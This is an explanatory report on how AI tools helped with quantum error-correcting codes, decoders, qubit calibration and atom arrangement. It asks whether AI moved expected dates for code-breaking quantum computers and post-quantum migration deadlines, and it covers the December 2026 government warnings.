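After 60 rounds, the search had found no acceptable circuit for one common operation on the 25-qubit surface code, but it found one when the researchers let it use neighbouring qubits.

The largest code in this study had 81 data qubits and stored one logical qubit. Code surgery in the Oratomic design would have to work on blocks of thousands of atoms storing more than a thousand logical qubits. Checking every combination of faults would be far harder at that size, because the number of combinations grows very quickly with code size.

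### From AlphaTensor-Quantum to language models

AI can also shorten the program itself. In 2024 Google DeepMind and its collaborators introduced AlphaTensor-Quantum, which used reinforcement learning to reduce the number of T gates in a circuit. T gates are resource-intensive operations that can be used to build Toffoli gates. The system represented the part of a circuit that requires T gates as a three-dimensional table of numbers. It then tried to build that table from as few simple pieces as possible, because each piece corresponded to one T gate.

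AlphaTensor-Quantum beat earlier automatic methods on a set of arithmetic circuits. For arithmetic used in Shor's algorithm, it matched the best human designs but did not improve on them. AI could therefore reproduce expert work on parts of a code-breaking program two years before the Google and Oratomic papers.

Researchers began using language models for similar work in 2026. Lahiri and Marquardt mention two studies from October that used them to reduce the number of Toffoli gates and logical qubits. One is by Gu and colleagues, and the other is by Google researchers, including Gidney and Babbush. Gidney and Babbush were also Drake's co-authors on the Google paper, and their October study appeared seven months after his "not yet" about this kind of search.

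### The gap in size

Oratomic's memory codes have between 2,610 and 5,278 data qubits, roughly four to nine times as many as the largest codes in Liu and Marquardt's search.

| Code | Data qubits | Logical qubits | Distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface code | 144 | 1 | 12 | 1 |
| Gross code | 144 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Best new 288-qubit code from IBM's search | 288 | 50 | 8 | 11 |
| AI-found code, checks of up to 9 qubits | 585 | 117 | 20 | 80 |
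| AI-found code, checks of up to 12 qubits | 585 | 121 | 24 | 119 |
| Oratomic's smaller memory | 4,350 | 1,224 | at most 20 | at most 113 |

The 585-qubit record code scores slightly higher than the Oratomic memory because of its greater distance, but it stores data less densely. Holding 1,224 logical qubits would take 11 blocks of this code, or 6,435 data qubits, about 50% more than Oratomic uses.

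Larger blocks are slower to evaluate, and their exact distance is harder to certify. However, the search does not necessarily become harder in proportion to block size, because codes in this family are generated from a small table of algebraic terms, and a table of the same size can produce a much larger block. Success at 585 qubits is therefore reasonable evidence that the method could work at 4,350, though none of these groups has tried it.

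The comparison with hill climbing also suggests that the gain to expect is mainly in distance. Among codes with about five data qubits per logical qubit, GPT-6.1 Sol's best program scored 113 and the best from hill climbing scored 74. Because this ratio is about the same for both, nearly all of the difference in score comes from distance, which was about a quarter greater for GPT-6.1 Sol's code. A greater distance can make a code fail far less often while saving hardly any qubits, which fits one possible reading of Huang's factor of 1,000.

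## AI in running quantum hardware

Researchers use AI to run existing quantum computers as well as to search for better codes and circuits. This could help a real machine meet the conditions that the March estimates assume. These include an error rate of 0.1%, a round of error checks every millisecond for Oratomic and every microsecond for Google, and a reaction time of 10 microseconds for Google.

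AI is used for three jobs on these machines.

| Job | Input | Output | Time available | Usual method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding | Results of the error checks | Whether each logical qubit has flipped | About 1 microsecond per cycle for superconducting chips, 1 millisecond for atoms | Matching algorithms |
| Calibration | Test measurements, or the error checks themselves | Settings for the control pulses | Hours before a run; during one, less time than the settings take to drift | Scripts and expert judgement |
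| Arranging atoms | A picture showing which traps are full | A path for every atom | Much less than the atoms' lifetime in the traps | Moving atoms singly or in rows |

### Decoding errors

In a surface code, an error usually changes the results of two nearby checks, and a chain of errors changes only the checks at its ends. Matching algorithms look for the most likely set of errors by pairing up the changed checks. They are fast but approximate. Other conventional decoders, such as Tesseract and Libra, are more accurate but slower. A neural decoder learns from millions of simulated examples to infer the answer directly from the check results.

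A decoder must process each cycle's results, on average, before the next ones arrive, or a growing backlog will stall the machine. It must also produce its output soon after the last measurement, because the next operation may depend on it. A decoder can keep up with the incoming results and still take too long to produce each output, just as a factory can finish a car every minute although each car takes a day to build.

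Neural decoders have done well in simulations of large codes, but their tests on hardware data have used small ones.

| Decoder | Largest surface code with hardware data | Largest surface code in simulation | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaQubit 2, full version | Distance 7, recorded | Distance 23 | Under 100 microseconds per cycle |
| AlphaQubit 2, real-time version | Distance 7, recorded | Distance 11 | Under 1 microsecond per cycle |
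| Neural network on a control chip | Distance 3, live | None reported | 0.55 microseconds for the whole feedback loop |
| NVIDIA Ising with matching | Distance 7, recorded | Distance 31 | About 15 microseconds per cycle at a 0.3% error rate |

Google's first AlphaQubit, from 2024, was slightly more accurate than matching on real data but far too slow for live use. *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) puts its decoding time at about 24 microseconds per cycle. Google also adapted it to the colour code, another flat code that may need fewer qubits but is harder to decode. In *Scaling and logic in the color code on a superconducting quantum processor* (2024), this version was about 300 times faster than the most accurate conventional decoder and three times slower than a less accurate one.

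Senior, Edlich and colleagues (2025) introduced AlphaQubit 2 in *A scalable and real-time neural decoder for topological quantum codes*. In simulations at distance 23, the full version made about seven logical errors in every 100 billion cycles, close to Libra's accuracy. The real-time version, a smaller network, made about twice as many errors as the full version at distance 11. Both versions made fewer errors than Libra on recordings from Google's Willow chip, after Google trained the two versions further on some of the chip's data. This training let them learn error patterns that standard simulations leave out.

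The simulated results assume better hardware than Willow, with a noise level of 0.15%. They also cover only storage, whereas a code-breaking machine has to decode errors during calculations. Senior and colleagues ran the decoder for up to a million cycles and found a small loss of accuracy at the largest distances. A million cycles take one second on a superconducting chip, and Google's 18-minute program would run for more than a billion.

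The reaction time is a bigger problem for Google's estimate. AlphaQubit 2 can take up to 500 microseconds to return an answer, and Senior and colleagues write that they have not yet tried to reduce this delay. If every reaction took 500 microseconds instead of 10, the 18-minute program would take about 15 hours. An attacker could still use the program against keys that stay public for days, but not against a Bitcoin payment waiting to be recorded.

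A much smaller network has already met the time limit on a working machine. *Real-time Surface-Code Error Correction Using an FPGA-based Neural-Network Decoder* (2026) describes a decoder built into the electronics that control a superconducting chip. It decodes in 124 nanoseconds, and the full loop from measurement to correction takes 550 nanoseconds, less than half the chip's 1.25-microsecond cycle. The corrections were about as accurate as those from decoding the same kind of data afterwards. But the test used a distance-3 surface code, which has only nine data qubits, and a larger code would give the network far more data to process in the same time.

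Splitting the work between processors is one way to speed up decoding for larger codes. *Learning to Decode in Parallel* (2026) explains that the original AlphaQubit could not split its work this way because it gave one answer for the whole experiment. The paper's network gives an answer for each stretch of time, and these answers can be combined.

### NVIDIA's claims and an outside test

NVIDIA (2026) launched its Ising models in April and claimed that they decode "up to 2.5x faster and 3x more accurate" than traditional methods. The Ising decoder is a network that corrects the simple, local errors and passes the rest to a matching program called PyMatching, which then takes less time because fewer changed checks remain.

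*Fast and accurate AI-based pre-decoders for surface codes* (Chamberland, Olle and colleagues, 2026) reports results only from simulation. The gains are largest for big codes on hardware with high error rates. At distance 31 and an error rate of 0.6%, close to the point where the surface code stops working, one model made decoding 3.4 times faster than the basic form of PyMatching alone. A larger model reduced logical errors by a factor of 4.7 but made decoding 3.1 times faster. At distance 13 and an error rate of 0.3%, all three models in the comparison made decoding slower.

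Both March papers assume an even lower error rate, 0.1%, at which there is less matching to do and the network can save less time. Even at 0.3%, the fastest combination took about 15 microseconds per cycle for a distance-31 code, compared with 29 for PyMatching alone. Chamberland and colleagues propose using several graphics processors at once to get below one microsecond.

*A Sim-to-Real Study of Surface-Code Decoder Benchmarking* (Manor, Erhili and Jebbouri, September 2026) tested the released models on recorded Willow data. In 278 of 280 evaluations, another decoder was at least as fast and accurate. At distance 7, NVIDIA's faster model made about seven times as many errors as plain matching.

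This was a hard test for Ising. NVIDIA had trained the models on larger codes with a different layout, so Manor and colleagues had to rearrange the Willow data to fit. They also timed the decoders on ordinary processors, although NVIDIA designed them for graphics processors. The models did badly on simulated data too, which suggests that the main problem was the change of layout rather than some feature of real hardware. The test therefore does not refute NVIDIA's results for large codes, but those results still have no support from a real machine.

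Manor and colleagues also checked how well simulations predict results on hardware. Simulations that gave each type of operation its own error rate ranked the decoders in nearly the right order, but simulated error rates could be badly wrong. One standard noise model, set up without data from the chip, underestimated Tesseract's error rate at distance 7 by a factor of more than 100. Simulation is therefore more reliable for comparing decoders than for predicting how reliable a future machine will be.

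### What a better decoder would save

A more accurate decoder lets a machine reach the same reliability with a smaller code, but the saving is modest on good hardware. On the hardware that Senior and colleagues simulated, increasing the code's distance by two reduces logical errors at least fivefold. Halving the errors with a better decoder is therefore equivalent to increasing the distance by less than one. For a surface code with a distance of about 25, this would save roughly 7% of the qubits. The saving would be larger on worse hardware, where increasing the distance helps less.

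AI could save more by making the colour code practical, though neither March estimate uses that code. AlphaQubit 2 decodes the colour code orders of magnitude faster than other accurate decoders, and its real-time version keeps up with a superconducting chip up to code distance 9.

Neither estimate depends on a neural decoder. Google's white paper does not mention one. Cain and colleagues used a customised conventional decoder based on belief propagation and localized statistics. Belief propagation repeatedly updates the probability of each possible error until the probabilities agree with the check results. If they never fully agree, the localized-statistics stage resolves the remaining uncertainty in small clusters.

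The full AlphaQubit 2 is already fast enough for Oratomic's one-millisecond cycle, but Senior and colleagues tested it on codes that store a single logical qubit. The smaller Oratomic memory stores 1,224 logical qubits in one block. That block would need a different neural decoder, which would probably be much harder to train.

### Calibrating and steering qubits

Each operation on a qubit is a pulse of microwaves, current or light, and someone has to set its strength, frequency and timing. According to NVIDIA, the best quantum processors make about one error per thousand operations. A code-breaking machine would have to maintain that error rate across thousands or hundreds of thousands of qubits.

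The best settings also change over time, for example when the electronics warm or cool. Operators normally stop the machine to recalibrate it. Stopping would disrupt Oratomic's designs, which run for ten days to many years, far more than Google's 18-minute program.

Google has tested reinforcement learning as an alternative. In *Reinforcement learning control of quantum error correction* (2025), a program slightly adjusts more than a thousand settings on Willow at once and counts how often the result of each error check changes. It then moves the settings towards values that produced fewer changes. The method can handle so many settings because each check depends only on nearby operations. In the distance-5 surface code, a check depended on about 300 settings on average.

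After experts had tuned the chip as well as they could, the program reduced logical errors by about another 20%. The qubits themselves improved by less than that. By the team's scaling rule, logical errors in a distance-5 code vary roughly as the cube of the rate at which the checks detect changes, so a 20% reduction in logical errors corresponds to about 7% fewer detected changes.

The researchers also deliberately made some settings drift. The program followed the drift, and the logical error rate was 2.4 times as stable as with fixed settings, or 3.5 times when the team also adjusted the decoder. With the tuned chip and AlphaQubit 2, Google reached a record low of 0.077% logical errors per cycle at distance 7. Senior and colleagues put the rate needed to factor an RSA-2048 number below one in 10 billion, which is millions of times lower.

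The team achieved these gains on a real chip, but in short experiments repeated many times, with a fresh logical qubit each time. Adjusting a machine during one long calculation is harder, because the program has to keep trying slightly worse settings to learn, and those add errors to the calculation. In a simulation of a distance-3 code, the benefit outweighed the added errors as long as the drift was slow. Another simulation, with almost 40,000 settings, found that learning took no longer on a larger code. Sudden disturbances, such as a high-energy particle hitting the chip, are too fast for the program, and the team says engineers must deal with those in the hardware.

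### Language models in the laboratory

Reinforcement learning improves a chip that already works reasonably well. A new chip first needs a long series of measurements to find and characterise each qubit, and an expert often has to decide what to try when a signal looks wrong. In *Vibe Calibration*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) gave this work to a language-model agent. Experts had first guided the agent through the process on a one-qubit chip and helped it with unfamiliar failures on a 16-qubit chip. The system turned their decisions into reusable instructions, with tests for whether to accept a result or go back a step.

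The agent calibrated 108 qubits on a 112-qubit superconducting chip in 4.7 hours. Xu and colleagues estimate that an expert would need 18 to 24 hours. In a direct comparison on 16 of the qubits, the agent took 0.6 hours and one expert took 3.8, and their results agreed on 14. The agent saved much of the time by working without breaks and diagnosing odd signals in under a second.

The agent was faster partly because it tuned the qubits less thoroughly. The expert tuned each qubit to the point where it was least sensitive to magnetic noise, but the agent only got near that point. Across the chip, the median time for which a qubit kept its quantum combination was 7.9 microseconds at the agent's settings and 14.4 at the expert's. The experiment also covered only single qubits. Two-qubit operations, which are among the main sources of error on such chips, were left for later, so the experiment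 provides little evidence about reaching the 0.1% error rate.

The choice of model also mattered. The best of the team's four fine-tuned models followed new instructions for a different chip in all six trials, while the two smallest failed.

Large machines will need this kind of automation, whatever its effect on error rates. At the agent's pace of about two and a half minutes per qubit, working through the 500,000 qubits in Google's estimate one at a time would take more than two years. The work would have to be done on many parts of the machine at once, and it would be hard to find enough experts for that.

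Other work with language models is at an earlier stage. In *Large Language Model-Assisted Superconducting Qubit Experiments* (2026), a system carried out two standard kinds of laboratory measurement from instructions in ordinary language. NVIDIA has also released a calibration model and *QCalEval* (2026), a benchmark that tests how well models interpret plots from calibration experiments, which is only one part of running a quantum computer.

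All these hardware results come from superconducting chips. Xu and colleagues expect their method to work in principle for neutral atoms, with new control software, and Google's team says the same of reinforcement learning. Oratomic's long calculations would benefit most from steering during a run, which Google has only simulated.

### Arranging atoms

Each laser trap in a neutral-atom computer catches an atom only some of the time, so the machine takes a picture to find the empty traps and moves atoms to fill them. The usual equipment moves atoms one by one or row by row, which takes longer as the array grows.

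Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used AI to assemble large atom arrays quickly, moving all the atoms at once. They trapped the atoms with a hologram, a pattern on a screen that shapes one laser beam into thousands of spots. Changing the pattern moves the spots and the atoms in them. Each move took about 20 small steps, because an atom escapes if its trap jumps too far or if the phase of the light changes too much.

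AI did only part of this work. A small neural network identified which traps in the picture held atoms, with 99.92% accuracy. The Hungarian algorithm, a conventional method, then took about 5 milliseconds to assign the atoms their destinations. A second neural network calculated the holograms in 52 milliseconds on two graphics processors. The team had trained it on holograms from a slower conventional algorithm, and it produced similar patterns more quickly while also controlling the phase of each trap.

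The best result, 2,024 atoms in an array of 2,025 sites, took two rounds of moves. The best array after one round had 2,016 atoms. The paper's time of less than 60 milliseconds is for one round. On average, two rounds filled 99.6% of the sites. At that rate, Oratomic's balanced design, with 11,961 atoms, would start with about 48 gaps.

Lin and colleagues calculate that the time would stay the same for arrays of up to 10,000 atoms, about the size of the smallest Oratomic machine. They have shown this only in simulation, and a larger array would also need stronger lasers, a sharper hologram, a wider lens and a better vacuum. Conventional methods are improving too; *ATLAS* (2025), for example, presents a planning algorithm that accounts for atoms lost while being moved.

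Assembling an array differs from moving atoms during a calculation. Oratomic's machine would have to move and measure atoms within every one-millisecond cycle, and the hologram screen needs about a millisecond for each of its 20 steps. The moves for error checks follow a fixed pattern that engineers can work out in advance, so a network that plans quickly would not help much. It could be more useful for replacing lost atoms, since nobody knows beforehand which ones will disappear. However, a 60-millisecond rearrangement would take 60 cycles, and the experiment did not test whether atoms could keep their quantum information during such moves.

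### Problems these experiments did not address

None of these experiments shows AI greatly speeding up work on supplying laser power, preventing atom loss, manufacturing chips or joining the parts of a machine.

Laser power limits how many atoms can take part in accurate operations at once. According to Cain and colleagues, laboratories have achieved such operations only in regions of a few hundred atoms, because the operations need intense light. Present machines also waste most of that light, because the laser stays on continuously but is used only about 0.1% of the time, in pulses that last about 200 nanoseconds and are at least 200 microseconds apart. Sweeping the beam from one group of atoms to the next could increase the number it serves by up to a thousandfold, but this is an optical engineering problem that decoders and calibration agents don't solve.

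Several groups have shown that they can keep replacing lost atoms while a machine runs. Holding atoms for longer depends mainly on the vacuum and the traps. Lin and colleagues showed that AI can speed up rearranging the atoms after a loss, but it does not keep them from escaping.

For superconducting machines, manufacturing also limits which codes engineers can use, so an AI search could find an excellent code that no factory can yet make a chip for. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* notes that high-rate codes might reduce Google's estimate from 500,000 qubits to about 100,000. But each qubit would need connections to seven others, some of them far away, and nobody had demonstrated that on a superconducting device. Google's researchers think the larger chip with simple wiring is probably easier to build.

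Joining the parts may be the hardest of these problems to speed up. Cain and colleagues list separate demonstrations of large arrays, accurate operations, error correction and atom replacement, and think these are compatible, but combining them at the necessary scale would still take substantial development. Calibration agents might save time, since every new part adds settings to adjust, but Xu and colleagues tested theirs on a finished chip whose parts already worked together.

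## Whether AI moved the expected date

In spring 2026, Google and Cloudflare both brought forward their deadlines for replacing vulnerable encryption, and neither gave AI as a reason. Neither March paper includes a prediction of when a code-breaking machine will arrive. AI probably had some indirect effect on expectations, because it contributed to the Oratomic paper, which alarmed people, but the effect looks small compared with the uncertainty about the date. In December 2026 AI did become an official reason to replace encryption sooner, but because of a danger that US agencies describe as separate from quantum computing.

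### How the press claim grew

The claim that AI had hastened the arrival of code-breaking machines developed over one week in April. Quanta Magazine reported on 3 April that Huang and his students had used a language model to find an error-correcting code. It also reported that the model found an efficient decoder, a detail TIME later left out. The decoder in the paper is a customised version of a conventional one, so the model may have helped with the customising. Quanta did not connect AI with any date. It presented the two papers as support for what some physicists already suspected, that powerful quantum computers were years away rather than decades.

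Ostrovsky followed in TIME on 7 April. The first half of his headline, "AI Helped Spark a Quantum Breakthrough", roughly matches the Oratomic team's account, but "spark" puts AI too early, because Bluvstein and Cain had set out to find the smallest code-breaking machine before Huang tried OpenEvolve. The second half, "The World 'Is Not Prepared'", quotes Bluvstein on the world's readiness for quantum computers. He wasn't talking about AI, but a reader who saw only the headline could easily think AI had created the emergency.

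Three days later Fenton went much further in Cointelegraph Magazine, writing that AI had unlocked a breakthrough that "dramatically accelerated Q Day for Bitcoin". Q Day is the day a quantum computer can break the encryption in use. His evidence on Oratomic was the quotations in TIME, where Bluvstein said that AI had accelerated the design's development. Fenton turned this into a claim about when a working machine would exist.

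He also wrote that AI-based "discovery pipelines" were helping Google to develop its own neutral-atom computer. Ostrovsky had reported only the job advertisement.

Fenton's own figures weaken his case. He counts two tenfold falls in the number of qubits needed, first from Gidney's 2025 estimate to the 100,000 of the Pinnacle Architecture, a February 2026 design, and then to Oratomic's 10,000. He credits AI only with the second. If the first fall took about a year without any AI that he knew of, the second is not a sign that AI changed the pace.

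These articles are not independent. Quanta and TIME relied on the Oratomic team for their accounts of the AI work, and Fenton relied on TIME. At least one other website has republished his column, but that adds no evidence for the claim.

### What the deadlines were based on

A migration deadline is the date by which an organisation means to have replaced its vulnerable encryption, not a forecast of when a code-breaking machine will arrive. An organisation that sees a one-in-ten chance of such a machine by 2030 has good reason to finish migrating by then, even if it thinks the machine will probably come much later. Gidney made this point in June, when he wrote that a chance above 10% is "dispositive" for anyone whose job is security.

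| Announced | Who | Deadline | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2026 | US government | 2035 | Future quantum computers |
| 25 March 2026 | Google | 2029 | Progress in quantum hardware, error correction and estimates for factoring |
| 7 April 2026 | Cloudflare | 2029 | Both March papers and progress in hardware |
| June 2026 | White House, for federal agencies | End of 2030, as far as feasible | Future quantum computers |
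| 5 December 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic, for their own systems | Mid-2027 | Weaknesses that their AI models found in current encryption |

Google published its date five days before the Oratomic paper went online. SiliconANGLE's *Google sets 2029 timeline for post-quantum cryptography migration* (2026) reported the announcement on 25 March. Google's announcement, *Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear*, gave the three reasons in the table and did not mention AI.

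Google set its deadline before the two papers came out, but Cloudflare wrote on 7 April that they had "prompted Google to accelerate" its timeline, and EFF, a digital-rights group, gave the same explanation that month. This is probably wrong for the Oratomic paper. Google may have heard something about the work in advance, since Huang had told a friend at the company about his AI results, but no public evidence connects that conversation with the deadline.

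The explanation is more plausible for Google's own paper. Gidney had found the improved program about nine months earlier, and his employer could act on it before publication. However, the estimates Google cited were for factoring, the problem behind RSA, whereas its March paper is about elliptic curves. Google may have left out the newer result because it was still unpublished, or because the older results seemed reason enough. Either way, this deadline isn't evidence for the claim about AI, because none of Google's authors credits AI with the elliptic-curve program.

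Cloudflare's decision is the best evidence that the Oratomic paper changed anybody's plans. Bas Westerbaan, who wrote the company's announcement, told Ostrovsky that the new research was "a real shock" and that Cloudflare would have to speed up considerably. In the announcement he gave three causes:

- Neutral atoms had turned out in 2025 to be easier to scale up than people expected.
- Oratomic had found much better error-correcting codes for them.
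- Google had greatly reduced the work needed to break an elliptic-curve key.

AI has a documented role only in the Oratomic estimate. Westerbaan did not mention it, although Quanta had reported it four days before. He had little reason to, because a company planning its defences needs to know how large the attacking machine must be, not whether a person or a program found the error-correcting codes. AI would matter to such a plan if Cloudflare expected it to keep reducing the size of the machine required. Westerbaan did warn that progress was hard to predict, but he attributed this to the way advances in hardware, error correction and software compound.

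AI may deserve some indirect credit for Cloudflare's date, but it is hard to say how much. Without the Oratomic paper, Cloudflare would still have seen Google's paper, the progress in hardware and Google's choice of 2029, and it might well have picked the same year.

An organisation whose upgrade will take years also has to set an early deadline, even if it expects a code-breaking quantum computer in the mid-2030s. Cloudflare had offered post-quantum encryption since 2022, and more than 65% of the human traffic it handled already used it. It still had to upgrade authentication, the way computers prove their identity to one another, and planned to do this in stages in mid-2026, mid-2027 and early 2028 before finishing in 2029. Organisations then also have to switch off the old methods and replace every password and access token those methods had protected, which Cloudflare expects to take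 years.

The emphasis on authentication is better evidence of expectations than the year is. Upgrading encryption is worthwhile even if the machine is decades away, because attackers can store encrypted data now and decrypt it later, but upgrading authentication early has no benefit if the machine is far off. Google gave priority to authentication in March, and Cloudflare inferred that Google was worried about a code-breaking machine as early as 2030. The inference is reasonable, but Google gave no such date in its announcement.

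### The June order

President Trump signed the executive order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026) on 22 June. News reports disagree about whether it changed the 2035 federal deadline. Otto (2026) wrote in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the order moved the deadline to 2030. Matishak and Martin (2026) wrote in *Feds* that agencies still have until 2035 to finish, but must move their most valuable and sensitive systems to quantum-resistant methods by 2030 for keys and by 2031 for digital signatures.

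The White House's *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026) helps explain the difference. It requires agencies to aim to remove "as much quantum risk as feasible" by 31 December 2030, which leaves room for some systems to follow later. This is closer to what Matishak and Martin describe. Military systems have stricter dates. The Department of War's *DoW PQC Strategy* requires them to support post-quantum cryptography by the end of 2030 or go out of service, and to use it by the end of 2031 unless an exception applies.

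The stated reason for the June order was the danger from quantum computers. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) gave members of Congress the same explanation, including the risk that adversaries are storing encrypted data to read later. The March papers may have influenced the order, since both teams had briefed or consulted the US government before publishing. But the change from 2035 to 2030 is not evidence about AI without some sign that officials were considering AI. The agencies gave such a sign in December, when they said they had accelerated the effort further as AI advanced.

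### What forecasters expected

Forecasts are more direct evidence than deadlines, but there are few of them and they answer different questions.

| Date | Who | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Survey reported by TIME | 39% chance of a dangerous quantum computer within ten years |
| 1 April 2026 | Aaronson | The two papers brought the date forward by "maybe a year" |
| 7 April 2026 | Cloudflare | Significantly sooner than the typical forecast of 2035 or later |
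| April 2026 | Technology chief of IBM Quantum Safe, according to Cloudflare | Attacks on high-value targets possible as early as 2029 |
| 1 June 2026 | Gidney | More than 10% likely "within years", but not more than 50% |

The 2025 survey came before both papers, so it can serve only as a baseline. If the risk is the same every year, its 39% chance over ten years is equivalent to about 4.8% a year. Aaronson's one-year shift would then raise the ten-year chance to the previous 11-year chance, about 42%. A change of three percentage points would be hard to detect in a survey, and it would be the combined effect of both papers, only one of which is known to have used AI.

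Gidney's forecast doesn't show a shift either. If the risk is again spread evenly over time, the survey already implied a chance of about 22% within five years, which is inside his range. The risk is probably lower in the early years and higher later, so the five-year figure could be well below 22%. But his range is wide enough to be consistent with no change in his view. He said he took the possibility seriously because the estimated resources for an attack had "plummeted over the past decade", and most of that decade came before language models could have helped.

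Cloudflare's forecast is the clearest statement that the expected date had moved, though the company did not say by how much. It attributed the change to the same three causes it gave for its deadline. The remark from IBM Quantum Safe's technology chief is much weaker than a prediction, because it describes only what the chief could not rule out.

Mikhail Lukin, the Harvard physicist in whose laboratory Bluvstein and Cain had worked, told Quanta that the Oratomic projections were "broadly in line with what we and others have estimated". Lukin co-founded QuEra, a company that builds neutral-atom computers, so he has a reason to say that builders of these machines already knew. If he is right, the paper changed expectations more outside the field than within it, and security staff such as Westerbaan may have been catching up with what the builders already believed.

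### How much time a smaller machine saves

Even if AI deserved all the credit for the new Oratomic codes, it would be hard to say how much sooner a machine would arrive. With an older code in the memory, the smallest Oratomic machine would need about 49,000 atoms rather than 9,739, roughly five times as many. If the number of atoms that can compute together doubled every year, hardware would take about 2.3 years to grow that much. If it quadrupled every year, hardware would take about 1.2 years. These growth rates are invented, and both results overstate AI's part because most of the fivefold reduction comes from a family of codes that researchers already knew.

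The time saved could also be zero, because a design only has to be ready when engineers can build it. Suppose that nobody can make 10,000 atoms compute together before 2032, and that without AI somebody would have found equally good codes in 2028. Finding them in 2026 would then not make the machine arrive any sooner, unless the early discovery changed what engineers did in the meantime.

AI may have moved the expected date by helping to attract investment. The Oratomic team founded a company to build its design, and the company had raised $775 million by October 2026. That money could bring the date forward by paying for people and equipment, whether people or AI found the error-correcting codes. If AI made the design possible and the design attracted the investors, this could be AI's largest effect on the actual date. But the investors were also backing Preskill's reputation and Endres's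 record-breaking atom array, and nobody can say how much less they would have offered if the design had needed a machine several times larger.

Google's move into neutral atoms is a weaker case for AI having moved the expected date. A second large competitor could also bring the date forward, but there is no good evidence that AI influenced Google's decision. Google announced its own programme on 24 March, six days before the Oratomic paper appeared, and Cloudflare thought the paper explained the move. But Google told Ostrovsky that it had been assessing the technology for "multiple years", and it had invested in QuEra in 2024.

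### The distance still to go

The largest remaining obstacle is making thousands of atoms calculate together, with constant error correction, for days or years.

| | Existing neutral-atom machines | Oratomic designs for an elliptic-curve key |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms held in traps | About 11,000 (November 2026) | 9,739 to about 26,000 |
| Atoms running quantum algorithms | 280 (2023) | 9,739 to about 26,000 |
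| Logical qubits | About 96 (January 2026) | More than 1,200 |
| Continuous error correction, one round per millisecond | Not yet shown for days | About 10 days to 3 years |

The first row changed most during 2026, rising from the 6,100 atoms that Caltech had held without computing to about 11,000 by November. The second row is harder to improve. Lukin's laboratory ran the experiment with 280 atoms, and Quanta wrote in April 2026 that existing quantum computers of all kinds typically had only hundreds of qubits. Going from 280 atoms to 9,739 requires about 35 times as many atoms and much greater reliability.

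The AI-assisted codes therefore helped most with the requirement that engineers were already close to meeting. Using fewer atoms also makes the other requirements easier to meet, because a smaller array needs less laser power and has fewer atoms to lose. But it doesn't shorten the calculation, and the machine still has to correct errors without interruption throughout.

Mark Saffman, a Wisconsin physicist and a chief scientist at the neutral-atom company Infleqtion, told Quanta he would be persuaded if a machine with 100 or 1,000 qubits completed "a million rounds or something" of error correction. At Oratomic's planned speed, a million rounds would take about 17 minutes. The ten-day calculation needs about 860 million rounds, on about 26,000 atoms. Thompson, the Princeton physicist with a rival company, called the assumed speed "aggressive" because within each millisecond the machine must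 check for errors, interpret the results, make corrections and replace missing atoms.

A demonstration like Saffman's would probably be better evidence about the date than another reduction in the number of atoms, because it would test whether the parts work together, which a design on paper can't do. Preskill took a similar view of his own team's plan, telling Quanta, "We just have to build these machines and see if they work."

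Google's design needs a larger increase in qubits than Oratomic's. Google's Willow processor has 105 qubits, and the March estimate calls for nearly 500,000, almost 4,800 times as many. But the calculation would take only minutes, so a superconducting machine would not have to run continuously for nearly as long.

### The December warnings

In the first week of December 2026, AI companies' discoveries led the US government to call for encryption to be replaced faster. The events came close together, and several news reports confused them with one another or with quantum computing.

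*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that on Monday 30 November Anthropic announced that unreleased AI models had found a theoretical attack on encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. The research weakened the mathematical case for two of these standards, which rely on structures called lattices. Anthropic said the attack had no practical consequences for present security, and independent cryptographers agreed it was not practical. The finding concerns the strength of the replacement encryption and doesn't make a quantum computer any easier to build.

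Two days later the NSA, which sets the rules for protecting classified US government systems, told the operators of those systems to speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography immediately (NSA, 2026). It explained that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agency described this threat as coming "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing", so it was warning of a separate threat rather than giving a new estimate of the quantum one.

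On the same day, the NSA, the White House cyber office and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued the *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances*. They judged that the advances did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" to the encryption concerned, and said the government had further accelerated its June effort as AI capabilities grew.

Eight technology companies, including Google, Cloudflare, OpenAI and Anthropic, supported the call in a joint statement. Google added in *Supporting the U.S. government's guidance on post-quantum cryptography* (Adkins, 2026) that it had been promoting the change since 2015.

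The NSA may not have been reacting to Anthropic's lattice research, although that was a natural assumption and Otto presented the warning as following from the research. Matishak and Martin were more careful, noting that the NSA had referred to several companies and left the lattice standards unchanged in its guidance. If the lattice research had alarmed the agency, it would have been odd to tell everyone to adopt those standards faster.

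OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement on Saturday 5 December that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics of some existing encryption while testing unreleased models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, also said the discovery was about other algorithms in current use, and called it new and valid but not an immediate threat.

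Officials have published nothing that connects these discoveries with the size, speed or arrival date of a quantum computer. They have not named the affected algorithms, and the two companies do not plan to publish their methods. Outside researchers therefore have to take the finding largely on trust, as they did with Google's hidden circuits, but this time the companies have not offered a zero-knowledge proof.

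The NSA's advice is weak evidence. For systems that cannot be upgraded yet, the agency suggested larger versions of established methods, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, which would do little against a quantum computer. But it did not say that any of the older methods it told operators to remove had been broken or weakened, and none of them had its approval for these systems anyway.

Some of the coverage repeated April's confusion in reverse. Newsweek's headline for Paoletto (2026), *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, presented the warning as being about quantum computing, although Paoletto explained in the article that the discoveries were an additional threat. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) began by saying the government had warned that AI models were getting closer to cracking the encryption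 behind modern life. The agencies' wording was milder, and the experts Geller consulted saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

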